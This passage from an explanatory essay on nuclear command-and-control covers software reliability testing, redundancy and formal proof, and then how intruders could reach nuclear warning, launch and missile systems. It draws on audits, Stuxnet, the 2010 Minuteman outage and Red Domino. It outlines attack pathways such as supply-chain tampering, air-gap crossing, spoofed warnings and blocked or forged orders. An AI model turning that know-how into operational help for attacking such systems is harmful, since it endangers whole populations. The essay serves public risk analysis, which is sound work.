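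The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers, treated the telephone example very differently, finding that the long-distance network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. Both Parnas and Charles Seitz of the Eastport group sat on the advisory panel, but the study's conclusion was closer to Parnas's. The Office saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically, which it defined as losing at least 90 per cent of its performance, the first time it was used in a real war. SDI officials replied that the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence had also entered service without complete system tests, but the Office had already judged Aegis too different from a full missile defence to serve as a model.

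A missile defence that failed during an attack would not have started the war, but Borning also worried that a false warning might activate it. The system would have had about 90 seconds to hit a missile while its motor was burning, too little time for national leaders to make a decision. SDI's director suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis. That would have reduced the risk in peacetime, but an accidental activation would be most likely to alarm the other side during a crisis.

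### How long a test would have to run

The amount of testing needed can be calculated. Suppose that dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is then e^(−λt). After *t* years without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/t.

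To show that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 1,000 years, testers need about 3,000 years without a failure, because 3/t must be no more than 1/1,000. If one failure occurs during the test, they need about 4,700 years. Forty-five years without a failure would show only that a warning system probably fails no more than once every 15 years. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test could not establish that.

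Running many copies at once shortens the test if each copy receives its own realistic inputs. Thirty copies could in principle finish in a century. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for an aviation standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

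They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as they found it and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure fell from 98 per cent per input after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard. The last faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

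Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 by a different statistical method. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about a program treats all failure rates as equally likely, then watches it run for *t* years without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* years without failing is t/(t + s). A program that has worked for ten years therefore has only an even chance of working for another ten. Better odds require evidence from outside the test, such as a good record with similar programs. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

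These results assume that the failure rate stays constant, that testers recognise every wrong answer, and that the program does not change. Changes are common, however, and Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of corrections introduce a new error. After a change, the old test record is only indirect evidence about the new program.

Test inputs must also resemble those the system will receive in use, which is the hardest condition to satisfy for nuclear warning. We can learn little from decades of quiet operation about how a system behaves in a crisis. As far as Borning could learn, nobody had tested the American and Soviet systems while both were on high alert, and doing so deliberately would have been reckless.

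Real crises also produce coincidences that few testers would think of. Borning describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when US commanders received four alarming reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Borning was more concerned about a computer error that coincided with a crisis, other mistakes, and alerts on both sides than about an isolated error, which he thought was probably not a primary risk of nuclear war.

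Simple devices can sometimes be tested enough, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of years. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program normally receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, they could check it to the aviation standard in about 16 months. This might work for a device that only compares two launch codes, but almost certainly not for a warning computer, which receives data continuously and may respond to a signal differently depending on what came before. Testers must also work out the correct answer for every test.

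Calculations that produce very small probabilities often leave out most of the system. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed launching about 50 Minuteman missiles on satellite warning. They would stay unarmed unless they received a coded command in flight. He calculated that even if 1,000 random signals a minute reached the missiles, the danger of one matching the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the arithmetic but calls it misleading, because the plan dropped the two-sensor rule and the Soviet Union might have detected the 50 missiles and fired back without waiting to learn whether they were armed.

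### Redundancy and separately written programs

Engineers protect against hardware failures by installing several units and using the majority output. They can do the same for software by having separate teams each write a program from the same specification, then using the result that most of the programs produce.

The benefit could be large if the programs' errors are independent. Suppose each of three programs gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. A particular pair will then fail together once in a trillion runs, and since there are three possible pairs, the system will fail about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is roughly one failure in 90 million hours. But if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, Butler and Finelli's formula allows a rate as high as one failure in about 90 hours.

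John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result. Programmers working on the same problem may find the same cases difficult, and a mistake in the specification affects all of them.

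Separate versions can still catch many errors, but nobody can measure how much safety they add at the failure rates that matter here. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might then assume the programs fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Independence is easier to defend for the two-sensor rule, because a satellite and a radar detect different physical effects.

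Redundancy can even introduce faults of its own. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program. A correction to an earlier timing problem created a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would not synchronise properly when switched on. This happened just before the first launch and delayed it. Borning points out that the fault arose from the extra complexity of the backup arrangements.

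### What a proof covers

Formal verification relies on proof instead of testing. Because a program is a mathematical object, engineers can sometimes prove that it meets its specification for every input, including those no tester would have tried. Such a proof avoids the 3/t limit. According to a page from NASA's Langley Research Center, where Butler worked, engineers have "no choice" but to use formal methods because nobody can measure reliability at the aviation standard.

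In 1985 Parnas dismissed the idea of proving SDI software correct, partly because the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long. Size is becoming a weaker objection. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The work took years of specialist labour, but AI systems can now write long proofs that a separate program checks, so future proofs should take less labour. The most complex warning software may still be too large to prove as a whole.

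His other objection has held up better. Nobody could write a specification for SDI and know it was right, so Parnas did not know what a proof would mean even if he had one. Borning applies the point to the false warning of 1960, when a perfect proof that the software met its specification would not have helped because the specification did not account for the Moon. Borning suggests that "proof of relative consistency" would be a better name than "proof of correctness", since the proof only shows that two formal descriptions agree.

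A proof also normally assumes that the hardware works. In 20 years Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer despite a hardware failure, and he thought its assumptions were extremely unrealistic. A proof of NORAD's message software would probably have assumed a working chip, so it would not have prevented the false warnings of June 1980.

Verification is therefore most useful where engineers can state the whole requirement in terms of the machine itself, such as "No launch command passes without two valid votes." It is less useful for a requirement like "Report an attack only when there is one," because whether an attack is happening depends on events outside the computer, which the software can only infer from its sensors.

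### Sentinel and Golden Dome

The United States is now writing new software for its nuclear missiles and missile defences. The Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman missile with one named Sentinel, and to replace the launch centres and communications that control it. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported delays in Sentinel's software.

A delay is not evidence of a dangerous fault, and may mean that engineers are taking the time to find errors. The greater concern is that late projects often come under pressure to shorten testing. New software also starts without an operating record, however long the old system has run safely. But Parnas thought good software depends on experience with similar systems, and the Air Force has more than sixty years' experience controlling missiles in silos. The functions that matter most for preventing an unauthorised launch, such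 as checking codes and counting votes, are also simple enough to test heavily and perhaps to prove correct.

Golden Dome is closer to the system Parnas criticised. President Trump ordered work on this nationwide missile defence in January 2025, and the plans again include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. Computers are much faster than in 1985, and engineers have since gained long experience with interceptors based on land and at sea. That experience weakens the Office of Technology Assessment's complaint that the builders had no comparable system to learn from. But an enemy can still choose its decoys and tactics after the programmers have finished, and nobody can rehearse a full nuclear attack. Intercepting a missile in its first few minutes also leaves little time for a person to question a false warning.

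The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* recommends using as little software as possible in nuclear command and control, and using hardware instead wherever engineers can be more certain of it. It says the Department of Defense is unlikely to accept this advice, given the department's "headlong plunge" towards greater complexity. The advice is practical for launch controls, which need to do only a few things, but much less so for Golden Dome, which would need a large amount of software to track and intercept missiles.

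## How intruders could enter nuclear systems, and what security audits have found

Intruders look for accidental software faults like those described so far, or create new ones. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study by experts who advise the US defence secretary, ranks attackers in six tiers. The bottom two mostly use known flaws, and the middle two can discover new ones. The top two can spend billions of dollars and several years planting flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The Board thought only a few countries could do this, including the United States, China and Russia.

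### Suppliers, technicians, insiders and support systems

An intruder can reach equipment through a supplier before the military installs it. One country may design a computer chip, another manufacture it and a third assemble it into a product, and Borja notes that a feature hidden along the way is almost impossible to detect afterwards. The Pentagon has limited power to change this, and a Defense Science Board (2017) study of supply chains called it "a far less influential buyer" than it had once been. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Air Force had skipped some of its own supply-chain checks in two programmes with nuclear roles, the infrared warning satellites and a set of terminals for sending war plans by satellite. The skipped checks are not evidence that anyone tampered with either system.

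Intruders can also tamper with equipment after it leaves the factory. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence fitted 16 IBM electric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad with bugs that transmitted every keystroke. The typewriters had no software or network connection. American officials learned of the operation only because another country's intelligence service tipped them off.

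Intruders can also get in through maintenance. Many military computers have an air gap, meaning that no network connects them to the outside world. But technicians still carry updates and data across the gap on drives, discs and laptops. In 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, turned up on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks. Officials thought an authorised user had broken the rules by plugging in an infected USB drive. The Pentagon then banned such drives for more than a year.

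Doing less maintenance would leave known flaws open for longer. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), officials from one weapons programme told Congress's auditors that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months. Nuclear missiles are particularly hard to update. The Air Force schedules work on them weeks or months ahead, because when one missile is out of service, another may have to cover its targets.

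Insiders already have the access that other intruders must gain. Some mean harm, while others, like the user in 2008, help an attacker without knowing it. GAO also describes "near-siders", such as visitors touring a warship, who have no authorisation but can physically reach the equipment. The two-person rule protects the launch keys against a lone insider, but it is much harder to apply to everyone who writes software or handles spare parts.

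A weapon with no internet connection may still depend on electrical, navigation or supply systems that have one. GAO illustrates the danger with a 2013 data theft from the American retailer Target, whose payment system had no direct internet connection. Hackers got into the company's network through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor and took the details of 41 million customers. Radio and radar receivers are also possible entry points because they take in signals from outside. Borja counts the warning satellites as a pathway into the missile force, since a president might order a launch based on their data.

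She adds that none of these weaknesses alone would let an attacker retarget and launch an American missile, because the protections are layered. An intruder would more plausibly start by gathering information for a later attack.

### Stuxnet

The best-known case of malware crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin at high speed to separate uranium isotopes. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, though neither has officially admitted it. The computers that controlled the centrifuges were not connected to the internet, so the worm travelled on removable drives, and probably through the plant's contractors. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it broke about 1,000 centrifuges.

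Natanz was an easier target than a missile force in several ways. Its thousands of nearly identical centrifuges ran day and night under commercial controllers that the attackers could buy and practise on. The attackers could release one version of their malware, watch what happened and improve it. They also didn't need complete success, because each broken centrifuge slowed the Iranian programme a little.

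Stuxnet is weak evidence that hackers could launch a missile. A missile's electronics are largely purpose-built and secret, and a launch also needs valid codes and, normally, several people. Hackers would have to get every step right with no chance to rehearse on the real system. Stuxnet is much better evidence that a patient government can get into an isolated system, mislead the people watching it and stay hidden for months, which might be enough to disable weapons or corrupt a warning. Stuxnet will also become a closer comparison if nuclear forces use more commercial parts.

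### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board spent 18 months on its 2013 study and heard more than 50 briefings. Much of its evidence came from "red teams", government hackers who act as the enemy. Using tools that anyone could download, small red teams disrupted military exercises so badly that the organisers typically had to restart the exercises without the hacking.

On nuclear forces, the Board found more narrowly that the military had not assessed most of the systems from end to end against an attacker in the top two tiers, although it regularly checked that the weapons were reliable and ready. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the question for land-based missiles. According to Borja, President Obama ordered an examination of those missiles, which was code-named Red Domino, in 2010, and its conclusions are still secret. In 2013 the government apparently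 did not know how well most of its nuclear systems would withstand Russian or Chinese hackers, though untested systems are not necessarily weak.

Four years later, the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) recommended a permanent, independent red team that would imitate Russia and China and consider attacks through suppliers and insiders as well as remote hacking. The Board also wanted the Pentagon to certify that its nuclear forces could withstand such attacks, and said new nuclear systems should not be "networked by default". In December 2017 Congress required the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess the nuclear command and control system every year, but the results are not public.

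The Board argued in 2017 that the United States does not need complete confidence in its defences, as long as an enemy cannot be confident of defeating them. This makes sense for positive control, because an enemy who expects even some of the missiles to work has a strong reason not to attack. It is less reassuring about negative control, where a single forged order or convincing false warning might be enough to cause a disaster. Both of the Board's studies were mainly about whether the weapons would work when the president needed them, and much less about whether an intruder could cause their use.

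### What GAO found in 2018

GAO's auditors read reports by military test teams that had tried to break into new weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes. The auditors did no hacking themselves. Nearly all the major weapons that went through operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to threaten their missions.

The teams often got in easily. Two testers needed an hour to enter one system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a test official told GAO that such times mean little because a real enemy could spend months or years trying. Some programmes had installed commercial software without changing the default password, which the testers looked up online. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws that earlier testers had reported.

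Operators often failed to notice the intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made no effort to hide. When testers forced one system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system detected the testers, but its warning light was always red and people had stopped paying attention to it. Brown had feared that the same would happen with missile warnings. Unreliable computers are therefore less secure, because ordinary faults make intrusions harder to recognise.

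The tests probably missed many flaws. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers used simple or moderately advanced methods, generally did not test industrial control equipment and did not look for counterfeit parts. They also had none of the AI hacking tools that have appeared since. Some programme officials complained instead that the testers had received more information about the designs than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that a capable enemy has the time and money to obtain that information.

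GAO's results do not support an estimate of how many weapons in service are open to attack, because the auditors chose which test reports to read, the tests covered weapons still in development, and engineers may have repaired the flaws before the weapons entered service. But the auditors also met officials who were sure their systems were secure and could not cite a single test result. Those officials listed the protections they had installed, but officials in charge of the systems that failed testing could have given much the same answer.

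### Whether the tests included nuclear systems

GAO did not name the weapons, but its officials told the New York Times that the programmes under review included the Columbia-class submarine and the Sentinel missile. *‘Insert 2 Quarters’*, by Sanger and Broad, reports that the review did not include the B-21 bomber or nuclear warheads. Borja writes that the study included nuclear weapon systems, but her source is the same article.

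The evidence does not support the claim that auditors hacked America's nuclear missiles. Both programmes were under review, but that does not mean testers broke into either, because GAO examined some programmes through documents and interviews. In 2018 the new missile was also still at an early stage of design, with little for a test team to attack.

The evidence about the warning satellites is more direct. Most of their test results are secret, but a Pentagon document released in 2016 reported cybersecurity concerns. It also reported that nobody had ever completed a vulnerability assessment or a penetration test, in which friendly hackers try to break in. This matters more for nuclear risk than a weak password on an unnamed weapon, because these satellites supply the first report of an attack. However, the finding is ten years old, and the Air Force may have done the tests since.

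The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, designs, builds and maintains the warheads. In September 2022, Congress's auditors compared its practices with six basic steps for managing cybersecurity risk. The agency had fully taken four of them for its ordinary office computers but none for factory machinery and building controls. For computers inside the weapons, or in contact with them, it had taken or begun most of the steps but had no strategy for the threats specific to that equipment. Three of the seven contractors that run the agency's laboratories and plants did not think their contracts made them responsible for checking their subcontractors' security. In a 2023 follow-up, the auditors found that the agency was still in the early stages of listing the factory and weapon systems that might be at risk.

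The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, has since begun to examine the command system itself. Its *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), which started on 12 January 2026, is meant to assess how well the department has reduced the risks to "high-risk" nuclear command and control systems. The office does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, and when it does, many of the details will probably stay classified.

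### The intrusions of 2020 and 2025

Hackers have broken into the NNSA's networks at least twice. In the first case, which became public in December 2020, intruders got in through a supplier by hiding malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. Politico reported suspicious activity at several parts of the Department of Energy, including the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories and the office that transports nuclear weapons and materials. The department said the malware had reached only business networks. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the attack.

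In July 2025 other hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents within organisations. The Department of Energy confirmed that the attack had reached the NNSA but said that it had affected "a very small number of systems". Microsoft attributed the wider campaign to groups based in China. That October the trade publication CSO reported that intruders had used SharePoint flaws to enter the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. CSO's sources disagreed about whether those intruders were Chinese or Russian. There is no public evidence that they got from the office network into the plant's machinery.

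Neither case brought anyone close to launching a weapon. The NNSA looks after warheads, but launch orders go through separate military networks, so an intruder who controlled every office computer in the agency still could not send a valid order to a missile crew.

But business networks can hold parts lists, supplier contracts and employees' names, which would help someone tamper with a component or recruit an insider. The Kansas City plant supplies the nuclear force, so an intrusion there matters more than one at an ordinary government office. The public also relies largely on the affected organisations' assurances about how far the intruders got, some of which were given within days of discovering the intrusion.

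### Whether old equipment is safer

Until 2019 the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sends messages to its nuclear forces. When journalists and auditors drew attention to such equipment, generals often replied that its age protected it because hackers cannot reach a computer with no modern connections. Sanger and Broad partly agree, writing that some older weapons depend so little on computers or networks that they naturally resist hacking. The Defense Science Board also suggested in 2017 that engineers deliberately use some electro-mechanical technology.

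Borja disputes that age provides any protection. Floppy disks hold little data, which leaves less room to hide malicious code, and computers do not automatically run the programs on them. But criminals distributed the first known ransomware on floppy disks in 1989, and much of today's malware would still fit on one. The bugged typewriters in Moscow are another counterexample, since they were electro-mechanical.

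Pentagon testers examined some networks that were several decades old and "widely believed to be safe" from modern attacks. They found that technicians had added newer technology that was not in the original design and could let an attacker in. The people responsible for such a system may think it is isolated because it was isolated when they learned about it.

Old equipment is worth replacing even if nobody attacks it, because parts wear out and manufacturers stop making them. Designers of a new system can build in security from the start, which costs less and works better than adding it later. GAO also warns that an old system can endanger any newer one that connects to it or depends on it. But a replacement usually brings more software, more commercial parts and a need for frequent updates, and each of these gives an intruder more opportunities.

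Simplicity and isolation protect the old equipment, and engineers can keep both when they replace it. A new launch computer can use modern, well-tested parts and still have few functions and no outside connections. This is probably the best course, but it will take some discipline, because there will always be an argument for adding connections, which make a system cheaper to run and easier to monitor.

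### Fail-safe reviews

Cybersecurity audits usually cover one system or agency at a time. A fail-safe review covers the whole chain, from the sensors to the weapons. Reviewers look for any way it could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use, whether through hacking, human error or bad procedures. Such a review could therefore address negative control, which the Defense Science Board mostly left aside.

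The United States reviewed its nuclear safeguards at the end of the Cold War, under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick. The review reportedly helped persuade the Navy to fit coded locks on its submarine missiles. Until then, the Navy had relied on crews and procedures to prevent an unauthorised launch. Congress ordered a new review in its defence law for 2022. *The Cyber-Nuclear Threat*, a guide by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomed it as the first since the Cold War. The organisation said the review would be credible only if it included leading experts from outside the government and if Congress could oversee it. The findings do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the review met that standard.

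In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new round of reviews in every country with nuclear weapons, this time taking account of AI. Its article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that earlier reviews may have rested on assumptions that no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. The second assumption was doubtful for complex software long before AI, as Parnas and Borning argued in the 1980s.

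A review can only recommend changes, and the organisations that run the weapons may ignore them, much as NORAD's request for a test computer was not met at first. Secrecy makes this more likely, because few outsiders can tell whether the organisations have acted on the advice. Still, fail-safe reviews have a practical advantage over most proposals for reducing nuclear danger, because a government can carry one out without a treaty, inspections or trust in its rivals. If it finds and repairs a flaw, every other country is safer too.

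## What an intruder could do to warnings, launch orders and missiles

An intruder who got into a nuclear system could try to cause harm by making leaders believe in an attack that is not happening, by blocking or forging a launch order, or by firing a missile without any order. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system when they wrote *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, though the press had reported American sabotage of North Korean missile tests. The evidence therefore comes mostly from accidents and from insiders' accounts of past weaknesses.

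### A forged warning

An intruder who forged a warning would not need launch codes, keys or access to a missile, because the president would give a genuine order. But the false data would have to look like a plausible enemy attack, officers at several command posts would have to believe it, and the president would then have to launch instead of waiting.

The two-sensor rule is the main barrier to a faked warning. If an intruder altered only the satellite data, the radars would still show no missiles. Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, warn that the rule is "not infallible", because an intruder might interfere with the links that carry the sensors' reports. They are most concerned about "spoofing", creating false data that seem to come from a legitimate source. The United States spoofed Soviet air-defence radars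 in Cuba in the early 1960s to test the equipment and its operators. Many more people handle a missile warning than an air-defence report, so a missile warning would be harder to fake.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer imagine NORAD's screens showing incoming missiles one night during a crisis with Russia. They ask whether it could happen and answer "Absolutely", citing the false warnings of 1980 and 1983. Those accidents are good evidence that false data can reach a commander's screen, but weaker evidence that commanders would believe it, since officers rejected both warnings. But an intruder, unlike a broken chip, could choose a realistic number of missiles and wait for a tense moment.

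Officers would have little time to detect the deception. According to Borja, warning crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report an event to higher command. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2017, reprinted from the New York Times) that the president would have three to six minutes to decide. Blair told VICE News that corrupted warning data worried him more than any other kind of hacking (*The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*). Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, replied that there were "many different levels of safeguards". He would not discuss specifics, so outsiders cannot tell how well those safeguards would detect forged data.

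It is also hard to see who would forge an attack. If Russia made the United States believe that Russian missiles were on their way, it would risk a real nuclear strike in return. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a rival state would be more likely to disrupt the warning system to hide a real attack, and that the most likely forger is a third party or a non-state group. But Unal (2018), in *Cyber Armageddon*, writes that attacking nuclear systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* puts the necessary resources in the billions of dollars, which would exclude terrorists. Few actors therefore have both the means to forge an attack and a motive to do it. A capable third country that wanted its rivals to fight would have both, and spies could also corrupt the warning data by mistake.

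### Fifty missiles out of contact

Launch crews can lose control of their missiles without an intrusion. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of its Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force. VICE News reconstructed the night from Air Force emails, internal reports and telephone transcripts. A lieutenant called a support centre, said he had no idea what was happening, and broke off the call. At 3:17 an officer woke a colonel and first told him that nothing had launched and nobody was dead.

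The squadron's five underground launch centres normally take turns checking each missile's condition. That night one centre transmitted out of turn and jammed the line for the others. John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, described the result to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which compared it to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. The crews' displays listed the missiles as "down". After about 45 minutes the crews isolated the problem and put all 50 missiles under one centre. Three of the other four centres soon rejoined the network.

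Security teams surveyed the silos with television cameras, and physically inspecting all of them took several hours. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reported that the Air Force found no sign of malicious action and denied there had been a power failure. Early press accounts, which Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) repeated, had blamed a loss of power.

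Investigators traced the fault to a circuit card in one launch centre's computer. A maintenance worker had installed it about ten hours earlier, and it had come loose by a sixteenth of an inch, either from vibration or because it was never properly seated. Similar faults had cut off missiles twice in 1998. Borja found that the 1998 investigators had recommended changes to how technicians installed the cards, and that the Air Force never followed some of their advice. The 2010 investigators thought following it might have prevented or shortened the blackout. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on equipment to detect a jammed line, new software, and hardware to keep the cards in place. According to Air University's *Nuclear Sustainment*, missile units also had fewer spare computers of this type than the required minimum for over two years.

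The Air Force maintained that it could still have launched the missiles. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* said backup systems could have fired them, but nobody had activated the backups because the country was not on high alert. Blair wrote that the crews could not have launched on the president's orders. Both statements can be true, because an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio when the ground crews can't. But somebody would first have had to activate that backup, and the blackout lasted longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia.

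The loss of contact also weakened negative control, because it cut off the signal that blocks launch commands sent from aircraft. Borja points out that if someone had copied and broadcast those commands, the crews could not have prevented a launch. The silos' intrusion alarms were reportedly offline too.

One Pentagon official called the incident "not insignificant" but "not catastrophic". John Noonan, a former missile officer at Warren, called it "a big deal" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*, because the Air Force had lost control of 50 nuclear missiles through one small circuit board. The official was probably right about the immediate danger, because the United States still had 400 other land-based missiles, as well as its submarines and bombers, and an intruder who wanted to prevent retaliation would have had to disable nearly all of them at once. But Noonan was right to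 call it a big deal, because the system's design should not have let a fault in one computer cut off five launch centres.

### Red Domino

President Obama responded by ordering an investigation into whether an outsider could hack into the nuclear arsenal and launch an attack. The resulting 88-page report, Red Domino, was completed on 11 December 2011. It remains classified, but a group named Speaking Truth to Power has sued for its release.

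People with some knowledge of the investigation have given conflicting accounts of what it found. Blair, citing unnamed officials, wrote that the investigators found internet connections at the Minuteman silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems and put them out of service for days or weeks. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean".

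General James Kowalski, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, told senators that a roughly year-long study had found Minuteman "invulnerable" to anyone trying to get into its command and control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Secure*, which reports his testimony, does not name the study, but it may well have been Red Domino. Kowalski added that some supporting systems might have been vulnerable and that his command had already acted to close those gaps.

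His testimony is compatible with Blair's claim. A hacker who shut down a missile's guidance through a supporting system would have disabled it without gaining any power to launch it, and Blair claimed no more than that about the silos. Morris's denial is harder to reconcile with Blair's account, and Morris had worked on the report himself. Unal and Lewis also state that the silos had risky internet connections, but their source is Blair's article, so they add no independent support. Blair's claim plausibly describes a past weakness, which the Air Force has had more than a decade to repair.

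### Blocked and forged orders

Blocking a launch order is easier than forging one, because an intruder can block a message by damaging it or flooding the channel, while a forged message must contain the right codes. When the Pentagon tested new satellite terminals in 2015, ordinary faults stopped some emergency nuclear messages from arriving and corrupted others. A damaged order would probably fail its authentication check, so random errors are much more likely to prevent a launch than to cause one.

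In 2003, the Slammer worm, which overloads networks, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and shut down a safety display for five hours. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, who describe the incident, think similar methods might overload the links that carry nuclear orders, or those that leaders would use to calm a crisis.

Blair also made the best-known claim about forged orders. In *Hair-Trigger Nukes Risk Catastrophic Terrorism* (2003), he wrote that a Pentagon investigation had found a way into the Navy's communications network. Hackers might have been able to take over radio transmitters, such as the one at Cutler, Maine, and send a launch order to submarines armed with Trident missiles. In his later article, he wrote that this happened in the mid-1990s and that he learned of it from interviews with military officials. In both accounts, the Navy was so alarmed that it began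 requiring crews to confirm any unexpected order through a second source before obeying it.

Blair named no officials and cited no documents. He had served as a launch officer and advised the State Department, so he was well placed to hear about such a discovery. But he was also campaigning to take missiles off high alert, and the story helped his case. Unal and Lewis describe a similar rule that requires submarines to surface to check an order that comes at an unexpected time, but they give no source for it.

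Blair also does not explain how the hackers would have obtained valid authentication codes. He wrote that crews would previously have carried out the forged order immediately, but control of a transmitter would only have let an intruder send the message. The crew would still have compared its codes with their own. If the Navy did add a second check, though, it was evidently unwilling to rely on the codes alone.

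Unal and Lewis note that two-way communication can reveal a submarine's position, which is why orders to submerged boats normally go in one direction only. A crew that has to surface or raise an antenna to check an order is better protected against a forgery, but it is slower to obey a real one and easier for an enemy to find.

### The barriers to an unauthorised launch

To launch a Minuteman missile without the president, an intruder would have to reach an isolated network, obtain several secret codes and either persuade two crews to act or imitate them. The National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes, and the crews do not have all of them. Borja reports that the president's authorisation code is said to exist only in physical form, so an intruder could not find it even by searching every military computer.

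Most of the other barriers are people. *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker* (Jean, 2025) describes a crew in a launch centre 60 to 100 feet underground, waiting for an order that has never come. To cast its launch vote, the crew must turn a key and three switches at the same moment. A screening programme is meant to identify officers who might launch without an order or refuse to obey one.

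These barriers are strong against a rogue officer but would do less against someone who could imitate the crew's equipment. Blair pointed out that the missiles respond to a short stream of computer code and are "indifferent about the code's source". An intruder who could send commands without using the console would bypass the keys and the two-person rule, so the secrecy of the codes would become the most important protection.

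Officers at Warren are confident that this could not happen. One told Wiese that the missile complex is "off the grid" and that nobody could hack in. But he also said that it has no contact with outside computers "in most situations", which implies exceptions that an intruder could try to use. He added that the weapon system has no single points of failure. The 2010 incident is a counterexample, although the airborne backup was still available and the Air Force has since tried to correct the fault.

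In the most direct report of hackers commanding missiles, a German battery of Patriot air-defence missiles in Turkey supposedly carried out "unexplained" commands in 2015. Unal and Lewis mention the story, but it comes from technology news sites, and the Patriots were not nuclear weapons. The Diplomat's *Could Cyber Attacks Lead to Nuclear War?* (2015) calls a direct attack on a missile's command system a "highly unlikely scenario".

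Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer are more concerned that thieves might use hacking to help steal a weapon, for example by shutting down a base's security system during political unrest. They cite the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. Power was cut to the Incirlik air base, where the United States kept nuclear bombs, and the authorities detained its Turkish commander. Neither event involved hacking, and a thief would still have to get the bomb out and make it work.

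### The missile force under six principles

Borja used six principles from computer engineering to judge how the land-based missile force balances competing demands. Her evidence is mostly about physical precautions, because the details of the force's computer security are secret.

| Principle | What it requires | What the missile force does |
|---|---|---|
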